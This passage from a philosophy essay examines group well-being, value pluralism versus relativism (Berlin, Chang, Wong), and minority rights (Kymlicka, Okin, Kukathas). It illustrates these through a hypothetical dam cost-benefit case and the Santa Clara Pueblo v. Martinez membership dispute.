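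But some losses would have no individual victim. Suppose the government builds the dam and moves everyone to town, the last people to remember the river die content, and their descendants live happily as townspeople. The move will have changed who met and had children together, so most of these descendants would never have existed if the river had stayed. They cannot complain that the dam made their lives worse. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Lyon counts it among the likely objections to basing concern for groups on future individuals. The problem is easier to solve if the people, as a group, has well-being of its own. The same group would have existed with or without the dam, and without it would have lasted longer and fared better. This is one of the best reasons to take group well-being seriously. A normative individualist can still regret the loss of a way of life,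 but she has to say that it made the world worse, as the loss of a Vermeer would, without being bad for anyone.

### Adding the people's loss to the dam case

If only individuals are counted, the dam's gains of 920 exceed its losses of 800 by 120. Suppose an official adds a row for the people as a group and enters a loss of 200. The total falls to −80, and the dam fails the cost-benefit test. Any group loss above 120 would have the same effect, and nobody knows how to measure the group's loss.

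The official may also have counted the same loss twice. On a reductive view, a people's well-being is just the sum of its members', so she has. The people's loss is then the 780 already in the table, and adding it again would turn a surplus of 120 into a deficit of 660. If the people's well-being is independent of its members', the whole 200 is an additional loss. On a partial view, only part of the 200 is additional, and the rest repeats the members' losses.

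| Share of the 200 that repeats members' losses | New loss to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | −80 |
| A quarter | 150 | −30 |
| Two-fifths | 120 | 0 |
| Half | 100 | +20 |
| All | 0 | +120 |

To find out how much of the group's loss is separate from its members' losses, the official could imagine that none of the 80 had lost anything, perhaps because they had all found equally good lives elsewhere. If she still thinks the people as a group has lost something, such as the power to govern its valley, that loss is separate. If no loss seems to remain, the group's loss consisted only of its members' losses.

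The calculation is harder when members and group depend on each other. Wiland considers a scholar and her department, each of which benefits from the other's success. He uses invented numbers to show that a single discovery need not benefit her endlessly. Her well-being starts at 50 and the department's at 500. The discovery raises hers to 60, and because a tenth of the department's well-being depends on hers, the department's rises to 510. A tenth of her well-being depends on the department's, so she gains about another 0.1. The department then gains about 0.1 too, and the later effects are tiny.

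This answers the worry about endless benefits, but if the official adds the two gains together, she gets a little over 20 from a discovery that was worth 10 to the person who made it. It is sometimes right to count an effect on a second subject. A mother's distress at her child's illness counts in addition to the child's suffering, because the mother undergoes something too. But if the department's gain simply consists in the scholar's gain, there is nothing more to count. Similarly, if part of an opponent's −10 consists in her people doing badly, the safest rule is to count that part for her or for her people, but not both.

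Even if a group's loss is separate from its members' losses, it might count for less than a person's. Takahashi is inclined to give groups only partial moral status. If a loss to a group counts for 60 per cent of an equal loss to a person, the 200 becomes 120 and the dam's gains and losses balance. At any lower weight, the dam goes ahead. Other organised groups would also be entitled to rows of their own. The town has a council with its own plans, and the arguments for group well-being apply most easily to bodies like the power company. If the dam benefited these two by more than 80 together, it would again go ahead. The official may feel that the river people deserve a row and the company does not, because members identify with their people and depend on it in ways that shareholders do not depend on a company. But that reason concerns what the people means to individuals, so she could take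 account of it by counting what the members lose in common.

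## Whether pluralism about well-being collapses into relativism

An official who gives the river people a row of their own, or refuses them one, is applying some standard of what is good for people. They could ask why it should be her standard. If she admits that their values are as legitimate as the town's, she may seem to have no basis left for judging either. Critics of pluralism think it always ends in relativism, the view that value judgements are true or justified only relative to a framework and that no single framework is uniquely correct. Their argument goes like this:

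1. Several value systems are each justified.
2. No common measure ranks them.
3. Without a ranking, nobody can criticise one of these systems from outside it.
4. So anything a system endorses is good for the people who live by it.

The river people might welcome this conclusion, because it would stop an official from telling them they would be happier in town. But it also protects other value systems. In Nussbaum's example of women who grow up expecting to eat last, step 4 implies that eating last is good for them. Under step 3, the Yawuru also could not criticise the officials who took their children, since those officials had a value system too.

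The conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant the first three steps, because step 4 is about any system, not just the several in step 1. Someone can think that both the Yawuru and the townspeople have a sound idea of a good life without thinking that everybody does. And a system that outsiders can't criticise may still be mistaken in ways its own members notice.

Step 1 is also a stronger claim than many pluralists make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes claims about different value systems from the belief that there are several basic values. It holds that this belief has no bearing on whether a theory is relativist or objectivist. For example, a list pluralist who counts friendship and knowledge as separate goods has one value system containing two goods. Conceptual pluralists are more open to the charge of relativism because they have no master concept for ranking the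 others.

### Berlin's human horizon

In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, Berlin (1998) writes that people pursue many different values, but only a finite number, and that these values are objective because pursuing them is part of being human. A person with enough imagination can therefore understand why someone else lives by a value she doesn't share, and how she might have come to live by it herself. Berlin rejects the relativist view that preferring kindness to concentration camps is, like preferring coffee with milk, a matter of taste.

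This is a reply to step 3. If outsiders can understand a way of life, they can also say what is wrong with it. A townswoman might imagine growing up by the river and conclude that the elders are right about the salmon and wrong about who should speak at meetings.

But the common human horizon, the range of values that people can recognise as human, is too wide to separate good systems from bad ones. Berlin says he can understand how someone with enough false beliefs could come to see Nazi values as the only salvation. Nazi values are therefore within the horizon, so he needs other reasons to condemn them, and he gives two. The first is that the Nazis were wrong about the facts, such as in believing that some people are subhuman. The second is that a person may have to fight values that threaten the only form of life she can tolerate. People from any tradition could make the criticism about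 facts, but a relativist or a Nazi could also appeal to their own form of life.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berlin's account of value pluralism contains many ambiguities. At least one gap affects the argument that pluralism collapses into relativism. Berlin holds that all human beings share some values, but in this account he does not say which ones, or whether they are enough to condemn cruelty by people who have their facts right.

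### Comparing lives without a common measure

Step 3 also depends on the assumption that things without a common measure cannot be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives a counterexample from geometry. The ancient Greeks had no number for the exact ratio between the diagonal of a square and its side, but they could see that the diagonal was longer. Griffin describes a kind of incommensurability in which the ranking is clear because one value *trumps* another, meaning that any amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. An opponent of the dam may think that her tie to the river trumps cheap power. Then no finite score could represent her loss, and it would make no difference whether the dam served 900 people or nine million.

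In other cases neither option seems better. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, any slight improvement to the legal career, such as an office closer to home, would make it better than the musical one. But a shorter commute doesn't seem to settle the choice, so the careers aren't equally good. The same goes for a good life in town and a good life by the river, since a better bus service in town wouldn't seem to settle that choice either.

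Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that there is a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal, but Chang thinks we can still compare them. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang then assumes that a small difference in one respect can't make two things incomparable if they were comparable before. It follows that every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

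Critics question the small steps in Chang's argument. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument is probably a version of the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, even though the sand eventually runs out. "Comparable" may be vague in the same way as "heap". *Parity and Comparability* objects that Chang's assumption about small differences begs the question, because someone who believes in incomparability has no reason to grant it. Other philosophers, such as John Broome, think cases like the two careers involve only vagueness about which option is better.

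Boot (2008) explains in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* that Raz thinks reason cannot guide a choice between incomparable options, while Chang thinks many apparently incomparable options are on a par and that we can still choose between them rationally. But the argument that pluralism collapses into relativism fails whoever is right. Even if nobody can rank a good life in town against a good life by the river, both are better than a life of hunger in either place.

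Chang's reply is less useful when people disagree about well-being itself. She and others hold that a comparison makes sense only with respect to something, such as creativity. The townspeople might judge lives by satisfaction, and the river people by how well people keep up relations with their ancestors. Each side can then have a complete ranking, and they may still disagree. Parity helps someone who accepts both standards and has to choose, like the Yawuru father who moved to Perth for his children's schooling, but it doesn't help an official decide which standard to apply to everyone.

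Nussbaum tries to set a standard without ranking whole ways of life. She argues that people everywhere face the same spheres of life, such as death, bodily appetites and the division of scarce goods. Different customs are rival answers to these shared questions, and some answers can be worse than others. She also sets minimum levels for a list of capabilities. A life below those levels is unacceptable anywhere, but above them people may live in very different ways. A government can therefore act against the hunger of girls without deciding whether life is better in the town or by the river. People can still dispute which spheres are shared. For example, every society has to decide what it owes its dead, and a Māori philosopher could ask why relations with ancestors have no minimum level.

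### Wong's bounded relativism

David Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, concedes the most to the relativist. He accepts that there is no single true or most justified morality, and he calls this view relativism. But he holds that while more than one morality is true or most justified, many are not, so he can accept step 1 and still reject step 4. His argument also applies to disputes about well-being, because he allows that a morality can include an idea of what makes a life worthwhile.

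Wong starts from a conflict he knew as the son of Chinese immigrants in the American Midwest. His mother told him that she didn't understand the American obsession with happiness, because the most important thing was to fulfil one's responsibilities, above all to family. He half agreed with her, but he also wanted to be free to pursue happiness. He thinks this is an example of a wider contrast between relationship-centred moralities, which give priority to the duties of family and community, and autonomy-centred moralities, which give priority to individual rights and a protected space in which each person can live as she pleases. In the film *A Great Wall* (1986), a girl in China learns about privacy from her Chinese American cousin and objects when her mother opens her letters. Her mother is baffled that she should need permission to know what is going on in her daughter's life.

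Wong counts Confucian ethics, the Ubuntu ethics of southern Africa and the ethics of many Native American peoples as relationship-centred, and notes that people in some of these traditions treat land and water much as they treat human kin. He avoids making the contrast too sharp, because people on both sides usually recognise the same values but rank them differently, and the values can support each other. For example, Americans denied the vote to groups they did not care about or respect, so caring about a group can help secure its members' rights. The Yawuru who count human rights as part of mabu liyan would probably agree.

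According to Wong, these differences persist because morality's purpose is to help people cooperate without relying on force and to help each person put her conflicting motives in some order. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he compares a morality to a bridge. Nobody can design a good bridge on a whim, because it has to get people across and the materials have limits, but presumably more than one design will work.

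Wong derives three constraints from these functions. Every adequate morality must include a norm of reciprocity (returning good for good), because cooperation often conflicts with self-interest and people need some return to keep cooperating. It must be "justifiable to the governed", so nobody may defend subordinating other people's interests with falsehoods such as the natural inferiority of a race or the natural incapacities of women. It must also value accommodation, a willingness to maintain constructive relationships with people one seriously disagrees with. In the dam case, reciprocity suggests that if the townspeople take the valley, they owe its people a fitting return, and accommodation suggests that they should keep listening to those people even if they win the vote.

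Wong supports this view partly by appealing to "moral ambivalence", the loss of confidence people feel when they see that a reasonable opponent ranks shared values differently. Christopher Gowans, who reviewed Wong's earlier book *Natural Moralities* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suspects that few people feel it, and that those who do may feel it because they already lean towards relativism. He is more impressed by the argument that facts about human nature limit what a morality can be but still allow more than one.

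A universalist, who believes in a single true morality, can accept those facts too. She can say that one set of principles requires different conduct in different circumstances, so a duty to share fish might bind only people in a village with no shops. Wong answers that circumstances don't explain every difference. Two groups may face similar conditions and still give the same values different priorities, without either being mistaken.

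Gowans also asks what is true for someone who belongs to several groups. A few Confucian families living in the largely individualistic United States may have values that agree with their tradition but conflict with the country's norms. The 20 members of the river people who want the dam are in a similar position. If each person's mix of memberships determines what is true for her, Wong comes close to saying that everyone has their own moral truth, which he wants to avoid. He tells Marshall that belonging to a group does not by itself subject anyone to its norms, and that each person absorbs several influences in her own way. This leaves more room for dissent but brings him closer to that view.

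### A test: female genital cutting

Wong uses female genital cutting as a test case for his relativism. In *Between Moral Relativism and Moral Hypocrisy*, Earp (2016) notes that some philosophers treat the practice as a counterexample to any kind of relativism. In *Relativists and Hypocrites*, Nelson quotes Simon Blackburn's view that mutilating young girls so painfully that they can never enjoy their sexuality is "not OK, anywhere or anytime".

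The World Health Organization's term "female genital mutilation" covers practices ranging from a ritual prick to removing tissue and narrowing the vaginal opening. Wong's constraints give different results for different cases. If a community's elders say that girls need cutting because women can't control their desires, they are relying on a falsehood about women's natural incapacities, so the practice is not justifiable to the governed. Severe cutting would be hard to defend even without a false belief, because it can cause lasting pain and dangerous births, and Wong thinks a morality must also serve individual flourishing and meet people's physical needs. Blackburn describes a case of this kind, so a bounded relativist can agree with him.

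Suppose another community knows the medical facts, makes no claims about women's inferiority, and defends a small ritual nick as what joins a girl to her grandmothers. A universalist may answer that the girl has a right to decide about her own body when she is old enough. Someone who puts relationships first may reply that parents make many lasting decisions for their children, and that this one gives her a place among her kin. The three constraints don't settle this disagreement, and some readers will see that as a serious defect in Wong's account. But the objection from consent also applies to circumcising healthy boys, and Earp is right to warn against moral hypocrisy as well as relativism. Critics who accept the boys' operation and condemn the girls' nick need to explain why they judge the two differently.

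Wong also denies that accepting relativism simply means leaving others alone. A person who can't show that a rival morality is inadequate may still have to act on her own values, although Wong thinks that reduced confidence in them may properly affect how she acts. The community's approval alone doesn't make the cutting good for the girl in any of these cases, contrary to what step 4 would imply.

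### Whether the limits come from one tradition

A critic can accept that pluralism needs limits and still suspect that Western philosophers have chosen limits that favor their own values. For example, justifiability to the governed depends on the idea that people should be able to accept a morality without coercion or deception, which sounds a lot like liberalism. Wong says this idea reflects how morality evolved, as a largely voluntary way of cooperating. But parents and priests have enforced many moralities through fear, so his history may be selective.

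Gowans raises a similar problem about reciprocity. Wong draws on psychology and evolutionary biology to argue that self-interest is too deep in human nature for any morality to rely on pure altruism. Mahayana Buddhists disagree, because they believe that anyone can become a Bodhisattva, who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings, and that meditation shows people that they are not really distinct selves. To them, Wong has described people who have not meditated enough. If he insists that only empirical science can tell us about human nature, he commits himself to a scientism he says he wants to avoid. If he allows other sources of knowledge, people can use them to challenge his limits on morality.

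The limits may still be more than local, because an idea that begins in one tradition can be well supported by reasons that people in others accept. Agreement between traditions that differ about much else is some evidence that those reasons are good. Reciprocity does well on this test, since it is central to the Andean idea of living well, and Gowans mentions Buddhist moralities that also involve forms of it.

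Agreement can also result from power. Wong's example is rights in China. In the nineteenth century, British and other Western traders smuggled opium into the country, and the imperial commissioner in Canton tried to stop them. He studied a textbook of international law, with a missionary's help, to justify himself to the traders' governments. Wong thinks Chinese thinkers adopted the concept of rights because they had to address powerful nations in those nations' own terms, and only later extended it from states to individuals. Deskaheh faced a similar problem in Geneva. Agreement means more when people support a limit because of what happened to them without it, as with the Yawuru woman who recalled that her grandparents had no human rights.

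### Whether pluralism favours liberalism

Berlin wanted pluralism to support more than a few limits. He wrote that if pluralism is a valid view, and different systems of values can respect each other, "toleration and liberal consequences follow". The political theorist Matthew Moore argues that pluralism cannot show that liberalism is preferable to other political systems.

A pluralist who thinks that individual liberty must come before solidarity, piety or loyalty to ancestors in every society has adopted a general ranking of values, and many pluralists deny that one exists. If she gives up the ranking, she has to allow that a society that puts the authority of elders first may have made a reasonable choice among real values. In either case, her view of liberty favours liberalism and her pluralism adds no further support.

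Some liberals reply that if no formula ranks our values, people have to choose among them and need freedom to do it. But this doesn't show that each person should choose alone. A council might choose for a whole people, and Wong thinks groups have to make many such choices to cooperate at all. Other liberals say that a liberal society has room for more values than its rivals, but it doesn't have room for all of them. If a daughter gains a right to private letters, her mother loses a form of closeness she values. These liberals also assume that variety is good. Berlin himself traces that idea to early Romanticism and says nobody before the eighteenth century could have accepted it.

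Moore's conclusion leaves liberals with other arguments. One of the best comes from Berlin, who warns that people who believe in a single true answer tend to conclude that those who know it should command everyone else. People who have lived under a Chief Protector can want rights against him without holding a theory of plural values. But liberals still need such arguments, because in the dam case pluralism alone gives us no reason to prefer a regional assembly with one vote each to a council of elders.

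### Values that rest on disputed beliefs

Berlin criticises the Nazis for believing falsehoods, and Wong rules out hierarchies that depend on false beliefs. A townsman could criticise the river people in the same way. They say that the river is an ancestor, but he thinks it is only water, so he concludes that their attachment to it rests on a mistake and should count for less than his interest in a lower electricity bill.

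Wong's constraint doesn't support the townsman, since it concerns falsehoods that people use to justify subordinating others. The townspeople would pay more for power if the belief stopped the dam, but this would hardly make them subordinates. The townsman also needs to know how much of the value depends on the belief. A man who takes a useless pill because he thinks it will cure him no longer has that reason to take it when he learns the truth. But a widow who talks to her husband at his grave may believe that he hears her, and even if he doesn't, her visits can still be a way of staying faithful to him. The river people's attachment to the river is more like the widow's visits. They have lived beside it for generations, buried their dead there and taught their children to fish in it. The townsman accepts all this, and it would justify much of their attachment even if he were right about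 the water.

He may also have misunderstood the belief. In whakapapa, when people call a river a relative, they are saying something about what they owe it. Similarly, an adopted child is really her parents' daughter, and a blood test wouldn't refute that. Still, it would be condescending to decide that people who call a river their ancestor must be speaking in metaphors, since some of them mean it as a claim about how the world is.

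How much the truth of the belief matters depends partly on the theory of well-being. A hedonist counts the grief of the 80 whatever caused it. Griffin counts only informed desires, so he would have to take a view on what the river is. Anyone who rejects Nozick's experience machine because its pleasures rest on an illusion has the harder task of saying whether a life spent serving a river wrongly believed to be an ancestor is any better. She can answer that it is, because the river exists and the care people give it is real. But she has to admit that, if the townsman is right, part of what they value is missing.

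An official who doesn't share a belief can still respect the person who holds it. Hospitals, for example, let adult Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions without agreeing with them about blood. This approach doesn't require anyone to change their mind, but, like Sen's, it gives the river weight only while somebody values it. If half of the 80 came to think that the river was only water and stopped minding the dam, the surplus would rise from 120 to 520. A government could therefore strengthen the case for its dam by teaching children to reject their grandparents' beliefs about the river.

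Respect for sincere belief is also less neutral than it seems. Berlin thinks sincerity became a value only in modern times. Before that, Catholics gave Protestants no more credit for sincerity than we would give someone who sincerely believed that twice two is seventeen. The river people may feel that an official who praises their sincerity is politely telling them that their beliefs are false.

The official can also translate the value into terms that the townspeople accept. One test of a translation is whether the same conclusions follow from it. If the river is an ancestor, no other river can replace it, people owe it care even when they gain nothing, and they may not sell it. "Cultural heritage" does badly on this test, because a museum can preserve heritage after the valley has flooded. "An irreplaceable relationship that carries duties" does much better, and a townswoman who would never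 sell her mother's grave can understand it. But it leaves out the reason for the duties, so it may not help in a new case. If engineers offered to top up the river with water from another valley, the official would have to ask the river people whether it would still be the same ancestor.

The remaining possibility is that the townspeople change their picture of the world. Wong compares strong moral intuitions to the axioms of Euclid's geometry, which seemed beyond doubt until mathematicians developed alternatives that proved useful in physics. He thinks moral disagreement should lead to further inquiry. People who disagree about a river see the facts through different values and may not know what evidence the other side has, unlike friends dividing a restaurant bill, who know they are working from the same total when their answers differ. Wong likes a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic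 Daoist text, about a frog who is proud of his well until a turtle tells him about the sea.

A townsman who took this advice might come to doubt that only human beings can be kin, or notice that he had never examined his own view of the river as a resource, without coming to believe that anyone descends from a river. He might also listen carefully and remain unconvinced, and the river people might change some of their beliefs after listening to him. No government can order this kind of change, and the official has to decide about the dam long before it could happen. But she won't be able to tell a good translation from a bad one if nobody in her department has tried to understand what the river people believe.

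## When members of a group disagree with its values

In the table for the dam case, each of the 20 river people who want the dam gains 1. An elder might say, as some list pluralists would, that these 20 will lose as much as the other 80, whether they know it or not. An official who accepts the river people's account of a good life still has to decide whether it applies to members who don't share it.

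The 20 may have different reasons. A woman may love the river and want the dam anyway, because she can't afford to heat her mother's house. Her people's account of well-being describes her life well, and her +1 is her net gain after a real loss. Her uncle may think the elders have misunderstood their own tradition, and that people owe more to their living relatives than to a valley. The official can't settle that disagreement by asking the elders, because they are one side of it. A young carpenter may have no feeling for the river. The elder may suspect that the carpenter has adapted his wants to what the state left him, but the carpenter's ancestry isn't evidence of that.

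### Kymlicka on options and restrictions

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gave liberals a reason to protect minority cultures. He argued that a person needs options, and an understanding of what they mean, to form and revise her own idea of a good life. Her culture supplies both through its language, institutions and shared history. For instance, a person can't choose to become a guardian of a river where no one recognises the role or can teach it.

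A minority can lose its land or language through votes it had no chance of winning. A majority seldom faces this risk, because it wins the votes and schools already use its language. Kymlicka concludes that fairness to individuals can require special rights for minorities, such as control over land.

He limits these rights by distinguishing *external protections*, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, from *internal restrictions*, which limit what members may do, usually to protect the group from dissent. Liberals can support the protections, but they should object to restrictions on members' basic freedoms. Letting the river people veto the dam would be an external protection against 900 townspeople, while forbidding the carpenter to argue for the dam would be an internal restriction.

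Many rules both protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members. A veto that protects the group from a dam also blocks the 20 members who want it. A rule against selling land to outsiders protects the land and limits what its holders can do with it. So the distinction is more useful for classifying a rule's effects than for classifying the rule itself. Kymlicka also values culture for the choices it makes possible. A Māori guardian might find this backwards, since she doesn't think of her ties to her ancestors as a choice.

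### Okin's objection

Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, argued that promoting women's equality is in tension with preserving disadvantaged cultural groups. Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, sets out her case at length before rejecting it. Okin held that most cultures are patriarchal and that many minorities claiming group rights are more so than the society around them. Kymlicka would give such rights only to groups that are at least somewhat liberal internally. Okin replied that far fewer groups would meet this condition than he thinks, because much of women's subordination happens at home and is not written into law.

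A girl who grows up learning that she matters less than her brothers also learns that most of the options her culture offers are not for her. Okin therefore argued that women in a patriarchal minority have no clear interest in preserving their culture when the majority is less patriarchal. She thought they might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed to support their equality. She wanted the liberal state to discourage oppressive practices through education and, where necessary, punishment.

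The argument depends on comparing a woman's position in the two societies, and for an Indigenous woman that comparison has to include more than sexism. If she joins the majority society, she might gain equality with men but lose her language, her land and most of her relatives, and she might also face racism.

### Kukathas and the right to leave

Chandran Kukathas agrees with Okin that women's equality and toleration of cultures conflict, but he would give priority to toleration. He thinks the state should neither support nor reform cultural groups. He is a normative individualist, and he thinks groups have no right to survive. In his view, their leaders' authority rests on the acquiescence of members, who must always be free to leave. He would have the state annul a forced marriage if the bride appealed, but not try to reform the family that arranged it.

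Okin objects that if the state leaves groups alone, their elites stay in charge, that people may acquiesce because they were brought up to feel inferior, and that families can make it very hard for a daughter to appeal to anyone. Kukathas concedes that his scheme tolerates such inequalities of power. He answers that a state strong enough to correct them is more dangerous, because elites are also well placed to capture the state. His example is Australia, where mostly well-intentioned governments removed Aboriginal children of mixed descent, thinking the children would benefit.

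That is a good reason to fear the state, but it doesn't make the right to leave more valuable. Suppose a rule of the river people lowers a woman's well-being by 6, perhaps because only men may speak at meetings about the valley, and leaving would lower it by 10. If she stays, we can infer only that leaving would be worse for her. The more a person's well-being consists in relations with kin and a place, the more she loses by leaving, and the worse a rule can become before she goes. Someone who accepts a relational account of well-being should therefore put less trust in the right to leave than a liberal individualist does. Kukathas claims only that acquiescence gives a practice a minimal legitimacy, which is enough to make outsiders cautious. Even that seems generous when a woman who refused would lose most of what makes her life go well.

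Santa Clara Pueblo, an Indigenous people in northern New Mexico, sets rules for giving up membership in *Title IV* (2025) of its code. An adult who wants to give up her membership needs the Tribal Council's approval by a majority vote. She has 30 days to vacate her home on Pueblo land, and she loses the right to vote, and to farm, hunt, fish or gather plants there. She may never rejoin or apply to live there again, and a member who helps her exercise any of these rights can be fined up to $1,000. People can move away and remain members, so the code doesn't force anyone to stay, but a woman who wants to reject the Council's authority and stay near her family can't do both.

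Being able to leave also doesn't help people who want to belong but whom the group won't admit. *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the best-known legal case on dissent within an Indigenous people, began with a complaint about this kind of exclusion.

### Julia Martinez and the 1939 rule

Julia Martinez was a member of Santa Clara Pueblo, which then had about 1,350 members. In 1941 she married Myles Martinez, a Navajo. They brought up their children at the Pueblo, where the children spoke its language, Tewa, and took part in its religious life. But the Council had passed an ordinance in 1939 that, together with unwritten rules, treated children as follows:

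| Child's parents | Membership |
|---|---|
| Married, both members | Yes |
| Married, only the father a member | Yes |
| Married, only the mother a member | No |
| Unmarried, only the mother a member | Yes, by custom |
| Unmarried, only the father a member | No, by an unwritten rule |

The Martinez children would have been members if their parents had not married. As non-members they could not vote or hold secular office. They could not inherit their mother's home or her rights to use communal land, and after her death they would have no right to stay.

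Martinez first tried to enrol her daughter Audrey in 1946. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico in *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (1975), she pressed the matter constantly from 1963. When her representative refused to raise it in the Council, the Governor made an exception and let her speak there in person. Together with women in the same situation, she set up a committee, sent the Council a petition, and secured a meeting of the whole Pueblo. She also tried to have her husband naturalised, which the ordinance forbade. She and Audrey did not seek legal advice until 1971.

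They sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, in which Congress barred tribal governments from denying anyone within their jurisdiction "the equal protection of its laws". They argued that the rule damaged Santa Clara culture, because it excluded Tewa speakers who had grown up there and admitted children who had absent fathers and knew nothing of its customs. They did not ask the court to put American values above the Pueblo's.

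Judge Mechem accepted those facts and still ruled for the Pueblo. He thought a court that decided which traditions a people needed would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it", and that the people of Santa Clara should decide because they had to live with the result. This reasoning is incomplete because Audrey Martinez also had to live with the result, and the rule denied her a vote on it.

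The appeal court reversed the trial judge. In *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo*, Doyle (1976) weighed the Pueblo's interest in its culture against the women's interest in equal treatment, and found that the Pueblo had not shown how the membership rule helped its culture survive. If the problem was too many people for the land, the Council could have limited membership without discriminating by sex.

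### What the Supreme Court decided

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeal court. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion dealt with who could hear the complaint and did not decide whether the rule was fair, or even whether it broke the Act. The suit against the Pueblo failed because tribes, like other sovereigns, are immune from lawsuits unless Congress clearly removes that immunity, and nothing in the Act did so.

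The Governor had no such immunity, so the Court also asked whether the Act implied a right to sue him. The Act's only stated remedy is habeas corpus, which lets a person detained by a tribe ask a federal court to decide whether the detention is lawful. Congress had considered broader federal review and rejected it. Marshall concluded that Congress wanted both to protect individuals from their tribal governments and to further tribal self-government, and that allowing civil suits would serve the first aim but undermine the second. People in Martinez's position would have to rely on tribal institutions unless Congress decided otherwise.

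Justice Byron White, the only dissenter, replied that a right needs a remedy. At Santa Clara the Council both made the laws and judged complaints about them, so the decision left enforcement to "the very tribal authorities alleged to have violated them". Marshall interpreted Congress's actions more accurately, given the proposals it turned down, but White better described the position of Martinez, who had already spent years asking the Council.

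### What the Pueblo later did

In 2012 members voted overwhelmingly to change the policy, according to Indianz.com's *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012). The Council repealed the 1939 ordinance on 18 December 2014, and the federal government approved the repeal in February 2015. A child born since the repeal can become a member through either parent, if a majority of the Council approves.

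People born earlier with only one member parent have to apply. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Enrollment Code* (2026) requires the form to include questions about how well they know Tewa, how far they have taken part in traditional activities, and whether they have ever disobeyed the Council. An adult whose application succeeds becomes a conditional member for up to two years, with access to health care and the right to hunt and fish but no vote and no land assignment. The Council may then admit her, extend the period once, or refuse her permanently. It need not give reasons for its decision on an application, and no court may review that decision. A member's grandchild whose parent was excluded must first have that parent admitted, posthumously if necessary. The Pueblo originally called this procedure "interim", but the heading in the current code omits the word.

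The old rules had already admitted the children of married male members, so the people who have to apply are mainly those the rules left out. The reform treated future children equally but left many of the earlier ones dependent on the Council's discretion.

Supporters of self-determination can point out that the Pueblo ended the rule without a federal order, though Okin's supporters can reply that this took 68 years from Martinez's first request. Nobody can know whether a court order in 1978 would have brought reform sooner or made the rule a symbol of resistance and kept it in use.

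### Whether the state is a neutral judge

Under Okin's proposal, the state would protect women from their communities. Many tribes objected to giving federal authorities that kind of role. When Congress debated the Act, the Pueblos of New Mexico warned that federal courts, "lacking knowledge of our traditional values", would overturn their councils' decisions. A Crow representative said that an early draft would expose a tribe to investigation whenever a member disliked what its council had done.

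The history of the case supports their suspicion. The federal government, whose courts would have judged Santa Clara, held the Pueblo's land in trust and claimed the power to abolish its self-government. The government's commitment to women's equality was also recent. The four Supreme Court rulings against sex discrimination that Doyle cited all dated from 1971 or later. Some critics go further and say the case was easy for the Supreme Court because the Pueblo's rule matched federal attitudes to women. The legal scholar Bethany Berger disputes this in *Indian Policy and the Imagined Indian Woman* (2004), calling the case particularly hard.

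A state with a bad record can still be right about a particular tribal rule, and some Indigenous people wanted outside help. Frank Takes Gun, president of the Native American Church, told senators that an Indian had no way to secure his rights unless the tribal court chose to grant them. Emily Schuler, who came to the hearings with a former governor of Isleta Pueblo, complained that governors sometimes became "power hungry". The tribal council is not neutral in disputes with its critics either. Kymlicka's position falls between Okin's and the tribes'. He regards rules like the Pueblo's as unjust, but he thinks a state has no automatic right to impose liberal principles on a people it has colonised, except in cases of gross human rights violations.

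### Whose tradition the rule was

Before the 1939 ordinance, the Council decided the status of children of mixed marriages case by case, and it admitted some whose mothers were the member parent. But the Pueblo's lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that the ordinance put existing custom into writing. Mixed marriages had become common partly because members met outsiders at Indian schools and in jobs off the reservation. The elders worried about sharing a fixed amount of land among more people.

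Even the Council's authority to make the rule came from a constitution adopted under a federal law. In the 1920s and 1930s a quarrel over tradition had left the Pueblo with two rival governors. Its members agreed to let the local federal agent, Elizabeth Sargent, help settle the dispute, and at her suggestion they adopted a written constitution in 1935. The constitution gave the Council power to decide the status of children of mixed marriages, and in 1939 the Council replaced its case-by-case judgements with a rule.

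The Santa Clara ordinance of 1939 had mixed origins, partly colonial and partly the Pueblo's own. The District Court found that names, kinship and residence at Santa Clara had traditionally followed the male line, even though any fixed rule was a break with the past. Every Council from 1939 to the trial chose to keep the ordinance. Anyone who says that sumak kawsay is no less Indigenous for being recent should say the same of a rule from 1939. The ordinance's mixed origins weaken one defence of it, that changing it would mean abandoning an ancient custom, but they don't show that it was wrong.

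Martinez and her committee argued from language, upbringing and attachment to the Santa Clara Pueblo, which suggests that they were not outsiders. They would probably have rejected Okin's idea that their culture might as well die out. Okin also suggested that younger women should take part when a state negotiates group rights, in case older women have been co-opted. The cultural theorist Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, thinks this "smacks just a little of 'divide and rule'". He adds that for many formerly colonised peoples liberalism is neither simply foreign nor simply a value of the young. His warning is fair if the state picks the women. But the Santa Clara committee needed special permission even to address the Council, so a guaranteed hearing would have helped it, provided that the Pueblo's own members chose who spoke.

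### Speaking of "the values of" a people

In 1975 someone could have cited Santa Clara's ordinance as evidence that it valued descent through fathers, or the Martinez children's place in its ceremonies as evidence that it valued people who speak Tewa and keep up its customs. These two views led to opposite answers about whether Audrey should be a member. "The values of Santa Clara" could mean what the Council enforced, what most members believed, or what its traditions gave people reason to do. Julia Martinez accepted much of the tradition but rejected the conclusion the Council drew from it.

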